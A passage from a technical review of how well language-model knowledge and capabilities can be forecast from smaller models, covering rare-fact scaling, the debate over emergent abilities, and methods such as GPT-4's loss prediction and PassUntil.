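Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. They took questions with fewer than 100 matching documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). By extending it, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong specialized system. The paper's introduction mentions one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer.

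The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends the line to a model nearly 6 million times larger than that. If the line were even 10 percent steeper beyond the largest BLOOM model, the estimated size would fall by about a factor of four.

There are also two reasons to expect the line to overestimate how large a model must be to reach high accuracy. All the BLOOM models trained on the same text, so the fit describes what happens when models grow but the number of documents per fact does not. Accuracy also has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, so it probably follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and faster in the middle. A line fitted to the slow part would greatly overestimate the size needed.

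### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve that includes both model size and frequency. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the title, authors and other details against real publications, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. The researchers combined these results into a quality score between 0 and 1. One of them co-founded the service, but it agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

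For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the fitted formula was:

quality = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

z = 1.48 × log10(P) + 0.46 × log10(S) − 5.19

P is the number of parameters, which must be in billions for the constants to make sense. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public database. This count is a proxy for the number of training documents about the topic, which most developers do not disclose.

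For a topic with 1,000 works, a model with 8 billion parameters has z = 1.34 + 1.38 − 5.19 = −2.47 and a predicted quality of 0.08. With 405 billion parameters, z rises to 3.86 + 1.38 − 5.19 = 0.05 and the predicted quality to 0.51. The table also covers the rarest and most common topics in the study.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (preventing school dropout in rural areas) | 0.04 | 0.35 |
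| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 million (climate change) | 0.26 | 0.81 |

The formula also shows that extrapolating in a straight line can greatly overestimate the model size needed. For the topic with 32 works, it predicts a quality of 0.04 at 8 billion parameters, 0.16 at 80 billion and 0.78 at 8 trillion. With parameters on a log scale, a line through the first two points would not reach 0.78 until about 19 quadrillion parameters, more than 2,000 times the formula's figure.

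According to the formula, a model needs only about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. The quantization model, with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, predicts that a feature a tenth as common needs 5.5 times as many. The two figures measure different things because, as Smith and colleagues point out, additional papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones, so S does not measure how often a single fact appears. Models are also free to list any references, and they probably list the best-known ones.

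### How large the errors are

Size and topic together explain 60 percent of the variation in quality. For all but the lowest predictions, the typical error is 0.18 to 0.20, so a prediction of 0.51 could mean an actual quality anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed by as much as 0.23.

Smith and colleagues did not hold out any model sizes when they fitted the formula, but they also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not in the fit. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, four times as many as the largest model in the fit. The formula's prediction was close for the common topic, climate change (0.91 predicted, 0.90 scored), but too high for the rare one, rural school dropout (0.56 predicted, 0.43 scored). Each score rests on only ten references. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters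 for each token, while the models in the fit use all of theirs.

The paper estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, but its published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20,000 times smaller than one quintillion, though listing references is a different task from answering trivia questions.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used a larger set of models. The test had 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after Li removed ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91).

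Li left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from its accuracy. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 90 percent of estimates should fall within a factor of 3.2. These errors correspond to about 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. This is mostly a test of interpolation, because other models of similar size remained in the fit. Part of the close relation between size and accuracy also comes from how Li chose and grouped the questions. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not.

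On the second-hardest level, accuracy among open models rose by 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5 percent without step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 percent. At that slope, a model would need more than 6 quintillion parameters to match GPT-5.5, far more than anyone could have trained. The slope is unusually flat because Li built this level from questions that an open model with a trillion parameters got wrong. Even so, the example shows that a line fitted to low scores can produce an absurd forecast like the one for BLOOM.

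Kandpal and colleagues' more general conclusion, that rare facts require larger models, has held up better. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given model size rose by only 0.13 points per month, and the true increase could be zero.

Later training can still make a forecast wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5 percent in version 4.6 to 61.9 percent in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals to answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 points. A model may therefore know a fact but fail to give it on a particular test.

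### How much a parameter can store

Controlled experiments avoid these problems by using invented facts that no model has seen before. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They chose most of these at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate how much information a model needed to store.

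A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to store, and one of 300 universities takes about 8. With the other attributes, each person takes about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures to each fact, or about 2 million after 100.

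These results are for training on biographies alone. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained on data with seven "junk" tokens for every useful one. The last four values in the table follow from the reductions they report.

| Exposures per fact | Junk tokens per useful token | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 7 | 0.67 |
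| 1,000 | 7 | 0.77 |

With junk, raising the number of exposures from 100 to 300 multiplied the amount stored by about seven, whereas a tenfold increase without junk only doubled it. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. The number of exposures a fact needs, τ in the quantization model, therefore depends heavily on the surrounding text and on how developers label their sources.

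The total number of facts a model can memorize is easier to forecast. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that this capacity was proportional to model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that handle the vocabulary, also fit a model with 308 million. By the same method, the paper estimates that memorizing all 15 billion facts in the public database Wikidata would take a trillion parameters (about 67 per fact) and 100 passes through the data. But a forecast of total capacity does not show which facts a model will learn from ordinary text.

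### Forgetting between exposures

A model can also lose a fact between one mention and the next. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues wrote 120 passages about imaginary subjects and inserted them into the continued training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models trained on some passages once and on others ten times, 100 training steps (roughly 400 million tokens) apart. The repeats were either identical or paraphrased.

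Each exposure to a fact immediately raised the probability the model gave to the correct words, but the gain then faded. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The model learned a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it lost them.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, which supports the doubt that Michaud and colleagues raised about using the same τ for models of every size. Checkpoints that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than those that had trained on 170 billion, so more training helps mainly by providing more exposures.

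Chang and colleagues propose that each model has a maximum interval between mentions of a fact, beyond which it loses the whole gain from one mention before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains. The quantization model instead implies that enough data will always make up for a low frequency. Chang and colleagues estimated the maximum interval by extrapolating forgetting curves to zero and did not test it directly. The estimate also depends on the training procedure, and was dozens of times shorter with batches one-sixteenth the size.

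### When a model skips a whole set of facts

The junk-data results suggest that models store fewer facts than they could when they also have other text to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* examined this by mixing artificial biographies with educational web text in different proportions.

A model with 70 million parameters, trained on data that included 320,000 biographies, memorized almost nothing from them when they made up 25 percent of the tokens or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30 percent. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30 percent share to 80 percent at a 40 percent share. Accuracy jumped in the same way when the researchers kept the share fixed and increased the model's size.

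Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model remembered almost none of them after 512 billion tokens, even though it had seen each one about 3,000 times. If these biographies carry about as much information per person as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the model had enough capacity, because all 320,000 need less than 20 million bits and a model of this size could store about 140 million.

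The paper's explanation resembles the utility rule, with the model using its capacity wherever it lowers the average loss the most. A bit of capacity spent on a fact of frequency f lowers the loss in proportion to f. The same bit spent on web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text follows a power law with exponent α_N, that amount is proportional to N^(−(α_N+1)). The model should start to store the fact when the two benefits are equal, so the threshold frequency is:

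f* ∝ N^(−(α_N+1))

The biographies in each mixture were equally frequent, so they all became worth storing at about the same point, and accuracy jumped. Real facts differ in frequency, so average accuracy could rise smoothly even if each fact had a sharp threshold.

The quantization model gives the same relation between frequency and size, with s = α_N + 1. The researchers tested this relation with 10,000 biographies, which together made up 1 percent of the text, divided into 100 groups of different frequency. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy was below 80 percent.

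The loss on web text gave an α_N of 0.283, so the threshold frequency should have fallen as a power of parameter count with an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. Learning a fact ten times rarer would take 6.0 times as many parameters with the predicted exponent and 7.4 times as many with the measured one. For a fact a thousand times rarer, the figures are about 220 and 400. The loss curve therefore gave a reasonable forecast for rare facts when their frequencies were known and their format was uniform.

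Forecasts of training time were much less accurate. The researchers fitted a power law and an exponential curve to the number of steps needed to reach 40 percent accuracy, using mixtures with at least 30 percent biographies. At 25 percent biographies, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential curve did.

The test on real facts used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, with Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the minimum popularity at which a model knew a fact fell roughly as a power of model size. The exponent differed between families, so a forecaster would have to fit each family separately.

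### What counts as one exposure

A raw count of a fact's mentions gives each one equal weight, and some counts also miss mentions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, assumes that a sentence states a fact if it names both entities, so it misses sentences that use a pronoun for one of them.

Exact repetition and paraphrase also have different effects. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, identical passages produced larger gains at first, but the models generally forgot them faster, and by the end of the measurements the improvement was similar for both. Models trained on paraphrases also completed reworded sentences nearly as well as they recalled the original ones. Ten copies of a sentence may therefore help about as much as ten paraphrases on one test but less on another.

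Synthetic data can change how often a fact appears in training. If a developer has a language model rewrite an encyclopedia ten times, the facts in it appear ten times as often, and a count based on the public web will be far too low. The length of the rewrites matters too. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies. Because these entries were so short, each fact appeared more often even though the biographies' total share of the training text stayed the same. When the frequency of each fact roughly tripled, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

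Removing some facts from the training data can also help a model remember others. The 410-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the 1.28 million artificial biographies, even when they made up 30 percent of its training data. Keeping only a quarter of the biographies and repeating those more often raised accuracy to 24 percent. Keeping 56 percent raised it to 40 percent, but at 62.5 percent it fell back to almost zero. Near this threshold, a small error in the estimated number of facts could therefore make an otherwise correct forecast completely wrong.

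Even an accurate count may not be enough to predict when a model will learn a fact. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports that statistics of the training text predicted when models learned held-out facts, without recalibration. But in a randomized test with an artificial language, early in training, otherwise identical facts took more than four times as long to learn when the evidence for them was deeper in the statistics of the text.

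### Asking successive models about one paper

In an informal test, Eric Michaud, the lead author of the quantization paper, asked successive language models to describe one of his papers without looking it up, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Li describes a similar test about a Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

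Such cases are consistent with larger models learning rarer facts, but they are very weak evidence for it. People write about a paper after it is published, so a later model may know the paper because the training text mentions it more often. Google has not disclosed Gemini 3 Pro's size, and Michaud did not count the mentions or forecast when a model would pass the check. Li also found that models could respond very differently to questions about two researchers with similar citation counts, so even a well-chosen single case could be misleading.

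## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or does the test make it look so?

Most tests of skills, like tests of facts, mark each answer right or wrong. On some of these tests, models score no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger models do much better. Forecasters can't extrapolate from small models if the skills themselves appear this abruptly, but if only the scores jump, a different measure might reveal steady progress.

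### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. Performance stays close to random until models reach some threshold scale and then rises well above random, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

Their examples come from published results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

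In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the cause was its architecture or training objective. Google's later PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. A forecaster who took GPT-3's flat curve as evidence that scale would not help would have been wrong.

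The scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

Some jumps also look sudden because few models exist near the threshold. The Gopher results on MMLU include no model between one with 7 billion parameters, which scored at chance, and one with 280 billion. Performance could have risen gradually within that 40-fold gap.

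There is also no obvious way to tell in advance which skills will emerge abruptly. When two of the researchers sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they put several tests of simple arithmetic in the group that improved smoothly and a test of modified arithmetic in the emergent group.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^10. Raising accuracy per token from 80 to 90 to 95 percent then raises the share of right answers from 11 to 35 to 60 percent.

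The same calculation can start from the loss. If L is the loss per answer token, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−L), and the probability of getting all ten right is e^(−10L). The table assumes that L falls smoothly as a power law in parameter count, with an exponent of 0.35, close to the parameter exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

| Relative model size | Loss per token (nats) | Accuracy per token | Average tokens right out of ten | Whole answers right |
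|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50 percent | 5 | 0.1 percent |
| 25 | 0.22 | 80 percent | 8 | 11 percent |
| 220 | 0.11 | 90 percent | 9 | 35 percent |
| 1,700 | 0.05 | 95 percent | 9.5 | 60 percent |

The loss follows a single power law throughout, but the last column makes it look as if the smallest model lacks the ability. A small test would strengthen that impression. The smallest model answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would have a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

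Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. This matters for a forecast because a model with 80 percent accuracy per token could get anywhere from 0 to 80 percent of whole answers right. It gets 80 percent right if all the errors fall in the same 20 percent of answers, and none right if every answer contains at least one error.

They tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models got larger. But when they scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. These results show that the small models were making progress, but four models are too few to tell whether it was smooth, especially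 since the largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest only 6.7 billion.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the BIG-Bench tasks that a member of Wei's team had labeled emergent. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases used one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability. This percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those measures.

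Some jumps may also be due to chance. The paper lists at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, which multiply to roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). With that many combinations, a few would probably show a jump by accident.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained image classifiers whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a set correctly, the score rose abruptly. A scoring rule is therefore enough to cause a jump, but jumps may have other causes, and the researchers say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

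### Lower loss without better answers

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. They noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit. On tests where the model writes its answer, the jumps remained when they used measures that give partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those measures are themselves abrupt. BLEU, for example, compares runs of one to four words in the model's answer with those in the correct answer. If no run of four words matches, the score is zero, even for a perfect three-word answer.

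Wei and colleagues measured the loss of LaMDA models on the correct answers to six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. In all six, the loss fell as model size increased, even while the models' scores were close to random. The loss is therefore more informative than the scores, and it seems to show the hidden progress that a forecaster would want to detect.

For the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together on average, and separated only at the scale where accuracy also improved. The early fall in loss was therefore not a sign that the models were getting better at choosing the right option.

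Wei and colleagues attribute the shared rise to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model has no information about the answer to a two-option question but gives one option, chosen at random, a probability of 99 percent. Its average loss is 2.3 nats. A larger model that also has no information but gives each option 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69 nats. The loss is 1.6 nats lower, but accuracy is still at chance.

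The same effect complicates one of the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues. Jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when they used the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer. In the example above, the average Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 without any gain in knowledge. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from less extreme probabilities, although neither paper measures how much.

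Michaud's essay on the quanta hypothesis offers another explanation for smooth progress. A model may first learn simple mechanisms, such as one that recognizes the format of an answer, and only later learn the mechanism that finds the right answer. The table gives an invented example in which the answer is either "A" or "B".

| What the model has learned | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
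|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither format nor answer | 1 percent | 1 percent | 4.6 | chance |
| Format only | 45 percent | 45 percent | 0.8 | chance |
| Format and answer | 85 percent | 5 percent | 0.16 | high |

About 86 percent of the total fall in loss comes from learning the format. A model that has learned only the format cannot get below 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing between two options, or 1.39 nats with four options. A forecaster who saw only this stage might miss that limit and extrapolate the loss toward zero.

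Comparing the probability of the right option with those of the wrong ones avoids both problems, but in the LaMDA data the gap between them opened only when accuracy rose, so it gave little or no early warning. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so a small early gap there would have been easy to miss. Schaeffer and others returned to the probabilities of wrong options in a later paper on why prediction is hard.

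### Jumps in the loss on single tokens

Researchers can also avoid scoring rules by tracking the loss on individual tokens. Michaud and colleagues did this with Pythia models that had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the layers that handle the vocabulary. On some tokens, the loss stayed high until models reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. More often, the loss fell at several sizes.

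They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. If their hypothesis is right, predicting a monogenic token takes one quantum, and predicting a polygenic token takes several. A capability would then seem to appear abruptly if it depended on one quantum, or on several that models learn at about the same scale.

Suppose a capability needs five quanta, and the rarest is 1,000 times rarer than the most common. By the earlier calculation for s = 1.35, learning the last quantum takes about 170 times as many parameters as learning the first. A score that counted each quantum learned would improve over that whole range. If the rarest is only ten times rarer, the range shrinks to a factor of 5.5, and a developer who trained a few widely spaced sizes might see no partial success.

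The distribution of losses gives less support to the idea of discrete quanta. Losses fell into two clusters in the artificial parity tasks, but not in the Pythia models. In Pythia, losses near zero were the most common, but tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the mean loss. Polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several quanta, could still explain the intermediate losses.

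Some of the sharp drops could also have occurred by chance, because Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size and picked extreme examples from a large sample. They warned about this and suggested repeating the runs with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Other runs often show partial progress on a token where the first run showed a jump, so many of the apparent single-token thresholds may reflect differences between individual runs.

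### Comparing many runs of the same size

Repeated runs can also reveal jumps that an average would hide. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on a two-option test if it has learned a skill and 50 percent if it hasn't. If the share of runs that learn the skill rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent as models grow, the average score rises smoothly from 54.5 to 72.5 to 90.5 percent, even though each model scores either 50 or 95 percent.

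*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that emergent curves come from distributions of this kind. Capabilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, and the starting values and data order influence which ones it learns. To study this competition, the researchers continued training Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. This experiment provides indirect evidence about pretraining, and the mixture did not fully restore the original models' MMLU performance.

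The paper attributes the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format rather than the subjects. Earlier results that Wei and colleagues collected are consistent with this. At 7 billion parameters, Chinchilla and Gopher scored at about chance in all four broad subject areas, and the largest models did much better in all four. A shared obstacle such as the format would explain why such different subjects improved together. The MMLU threshold would then be a poor guide to when a model learns history or chemistry.

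Loss on single tokens and accuracy on whole tests could both depend on format in this way, but they improve at different stages of learning it. When a model learns that the answer must be a letter, its loss falls, but it gets no better at choosing the right one. Once it learns to link each letter to the option beside it, its accuracy can rise in every subject where it already knows some answers.

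*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for jumps during training in five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. Sharp improvements occur at random times, when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the model uses at each position. The paper also cites earlier evidence that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, and that larger models succeed more often.

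These findings make it more plausible that the model itself changes suddenly for some tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but that others persist across seeds and in models' internal mechanisms. The token results are consistent with this, because a model can partially improve at predicting a token that depends on several mechanisms even if each mechanism appears abruptly.

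If success depends partly on chance, a forecast should give the probability that a model of a given size will have the capability. Estimating that probability takes many runs. If none of ten small models learns a skill, the chance of success at that size could still be as high as 26 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so even an accurate probability would leave the result of that run uncertain.

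### Progress that the loss does not show

A network can change internally while its loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning the parity of a few relevant bits in a longer input. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

Barak and colleagues found that the gradients contained a weak signal about which bits mattered, and that training gradually strengthened the network's use of those bits. This is evidence against the explanation that training searched at random until it found them. As in the other parity tasks, finding only some of the bits did not lower the loss.

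For parity, even the loss on exactly the right examples is the wrong measure. Researchers would have to measure from the parameters how strongly the network responds to the relevant bits, which they can do because they chose those bits. For a skill in a language model, they would first need to identify the mechanism, probably in a model that already has the skill.

The experiment also concerns progress over time within one network. A smaller network that never learns the parity might contain a partly formed mechanism or nothing useful. Developers could treat hidden progress during training as a warning that a skill is about to appear in the current run, but it does not by itself let them extrapolate from small models to large ones.

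### Choosing a measure to extrapolate

The explanations call for different forecasts. If a strict scoring rule causes the jump, researchers should extrapolate accuracy per token and calculate the score for whole answers from it, allowing for errors that occur together. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous measures, or much larger test sets when a strict score is necessary. If an earlier, simpler mechanism causes the smooth progress, the same extrapolation could predict success too early or success that never comes.

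Adding two four-digit numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the sum has four digits, each a separate token. A model could estimate the first digit from the size of the numbers and guess the other three. It would get 1.3 digits right on average, compared with 0.4 from pure guessing, but it would get the whole answer right only once in 1,000 attempts. The number of correct digits would rise more smoothly than exact-match accuracy, but the early rise would come from better estimates of the first digit, which would not bring the model closer to carrying digits correctly.

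A smoother measure helps predict a capability only if it tracks the mechanism that later produces it. For addition, researchers could score each digit separately and compare sums with and without carrying. Improvement on the middle digits of sums with carrying would be better evidence that models are close to adding correctly than the same improvement in average digit accuracy. If accuracy on those middle digits stayed at chance, forecasters would have to measure the mechanism inside the model or accept that they could not predict the capability from small models.

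## How well have forecasts of capabilities from smaller models done?

Researchers have tried several ways to predict a large model's test scores before training it. Some extrapolate the scores of smaller models, some extrapolate the loss and convert it into a score, and some look for traces of a skill that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. Most published evaluations of these methods cover less than a tenfold increase in compute. The methods work best on tasks that the smaller models can do at least occasionally.

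### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

The forecast with the longest range comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It trained smaller models the same way, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reports that it was highly accurate.

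OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate, r, is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that, approximately:

mean of −log r = a/C^k

C is training compute, a and k are fitted constants, and the mean is over problems. The smaller models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

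This is impressive for a thousandfold extrapolation, but OpenAI does not give numerical errors, and it chose problems that suited the method. It included only problems that every model in a fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore left out those that the small models never solved, which are the problems that matter most for predicting new capabilities.

The mean log pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have the same mean log pass rate as two problems with pass rates of 30 percent each, but the first pair averages 50 percent and the second averages 30 percent.

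On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the larger of OpenAI's smaller models were less accurate, but GPT-4 did better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop in accuracy.

### From compute to test scores

Researchers often forecast a large model's accuracy on a test by fitting two curves to results from smaller models. The first relates compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, and the second, which is a straight line or an S-shaped curve, relates that loss to accuracy. The researchers put the large model's compute into the first curve to predict its loss, then put that loss into the second to predict its accuracy. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models.

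Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two-step method with a formula that goes directly from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On a test with four options per question, an accuracy of 40 percent gives a Q of 0.2. If α were 0.2, ten times as much compute would raise Q to 0.36, which is an accuracy of 52 percent.

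The Apple researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct formula's average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 points for the two-step method with a straight line and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve.

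Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because its errors compound. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.01-nat fall in loss. If the first step mispredicts loss by 0.02 nats, the accuracy forecast will be off by 4 points, even if the second step's curve relating loss to accuracy is exactly right.

They also tested a formula that allows one bend, like the one Caballero and colleagues proposed. Its average error was 2.5 points, slightly worse than the direct formula's 2.0, but each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks. A forecaster interested in a single benchmark would not have known in advance which formula to use.

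The researchers fitted the direct formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The formula can therefore predict how a skill will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

The forecast also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, the formula still worked for eight tasks. But on code and mathematics, models of every size scored no better than chance, even in the largest training run, which used 6 × 10^21 operations.

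### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in thousands of attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring such low success rates. For each question, a model generates answers until one or two are correct or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts.

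Hu and colleagues then fit the following formula, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants:

success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

The formula comes from multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the correct answer. It assumes that one wording of the answer is much more likely than the others, that the loss on every token falls at the same rate, and that a large enough model would answer perfectly.

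The table shows what the formula predicts if the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and α is 0.35.

| Relative model size | Success rate | Expected correct answers on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 percent | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.6 percent | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10 percent | 10 |
| 1,000 | 36 percent | 36 |

On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second probably would too. Repeated sampling would show that the second model succeeds nearly 600 times as often. The estimated success rates do not need to be very precise, because the fit uses their logarithms. Doubling a success rate of one in 100,000 changes its logarithm by only 6 percent.

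Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the smaller models to predict the largest model's performance on code problems and reported a deviation of 0.05 percent. The next-largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the forecast covered only a 1.6-fold increase in size, or about 2.6 times the compute. One accurate prediction over so short a range is weak evidence about the typical error.

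The formula did not fit every task. On some tasks, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues suggest that models might have several internal mechanisms for the same task that become useful at different model sizes.

PassUntil also can't distinguish lucky guesses from a partly learned skill. A model that guesses each digit of a four-digit sum will be right about once in 10,000 attempts, a success rate well within the range the method can measure. Hu and colleagues recognized this problem for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds much more often, and restricted the method to tasks on which random answers essentially never succeed. Even on those tasks, the success rate might first increase because a model has learned the format of the answer.

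### Rare outputs from a finished model

PassUntil measures rare successes in existing models to predict what larger models will do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead predicts how often a single, already trained model will produce a rare output when many people use it.

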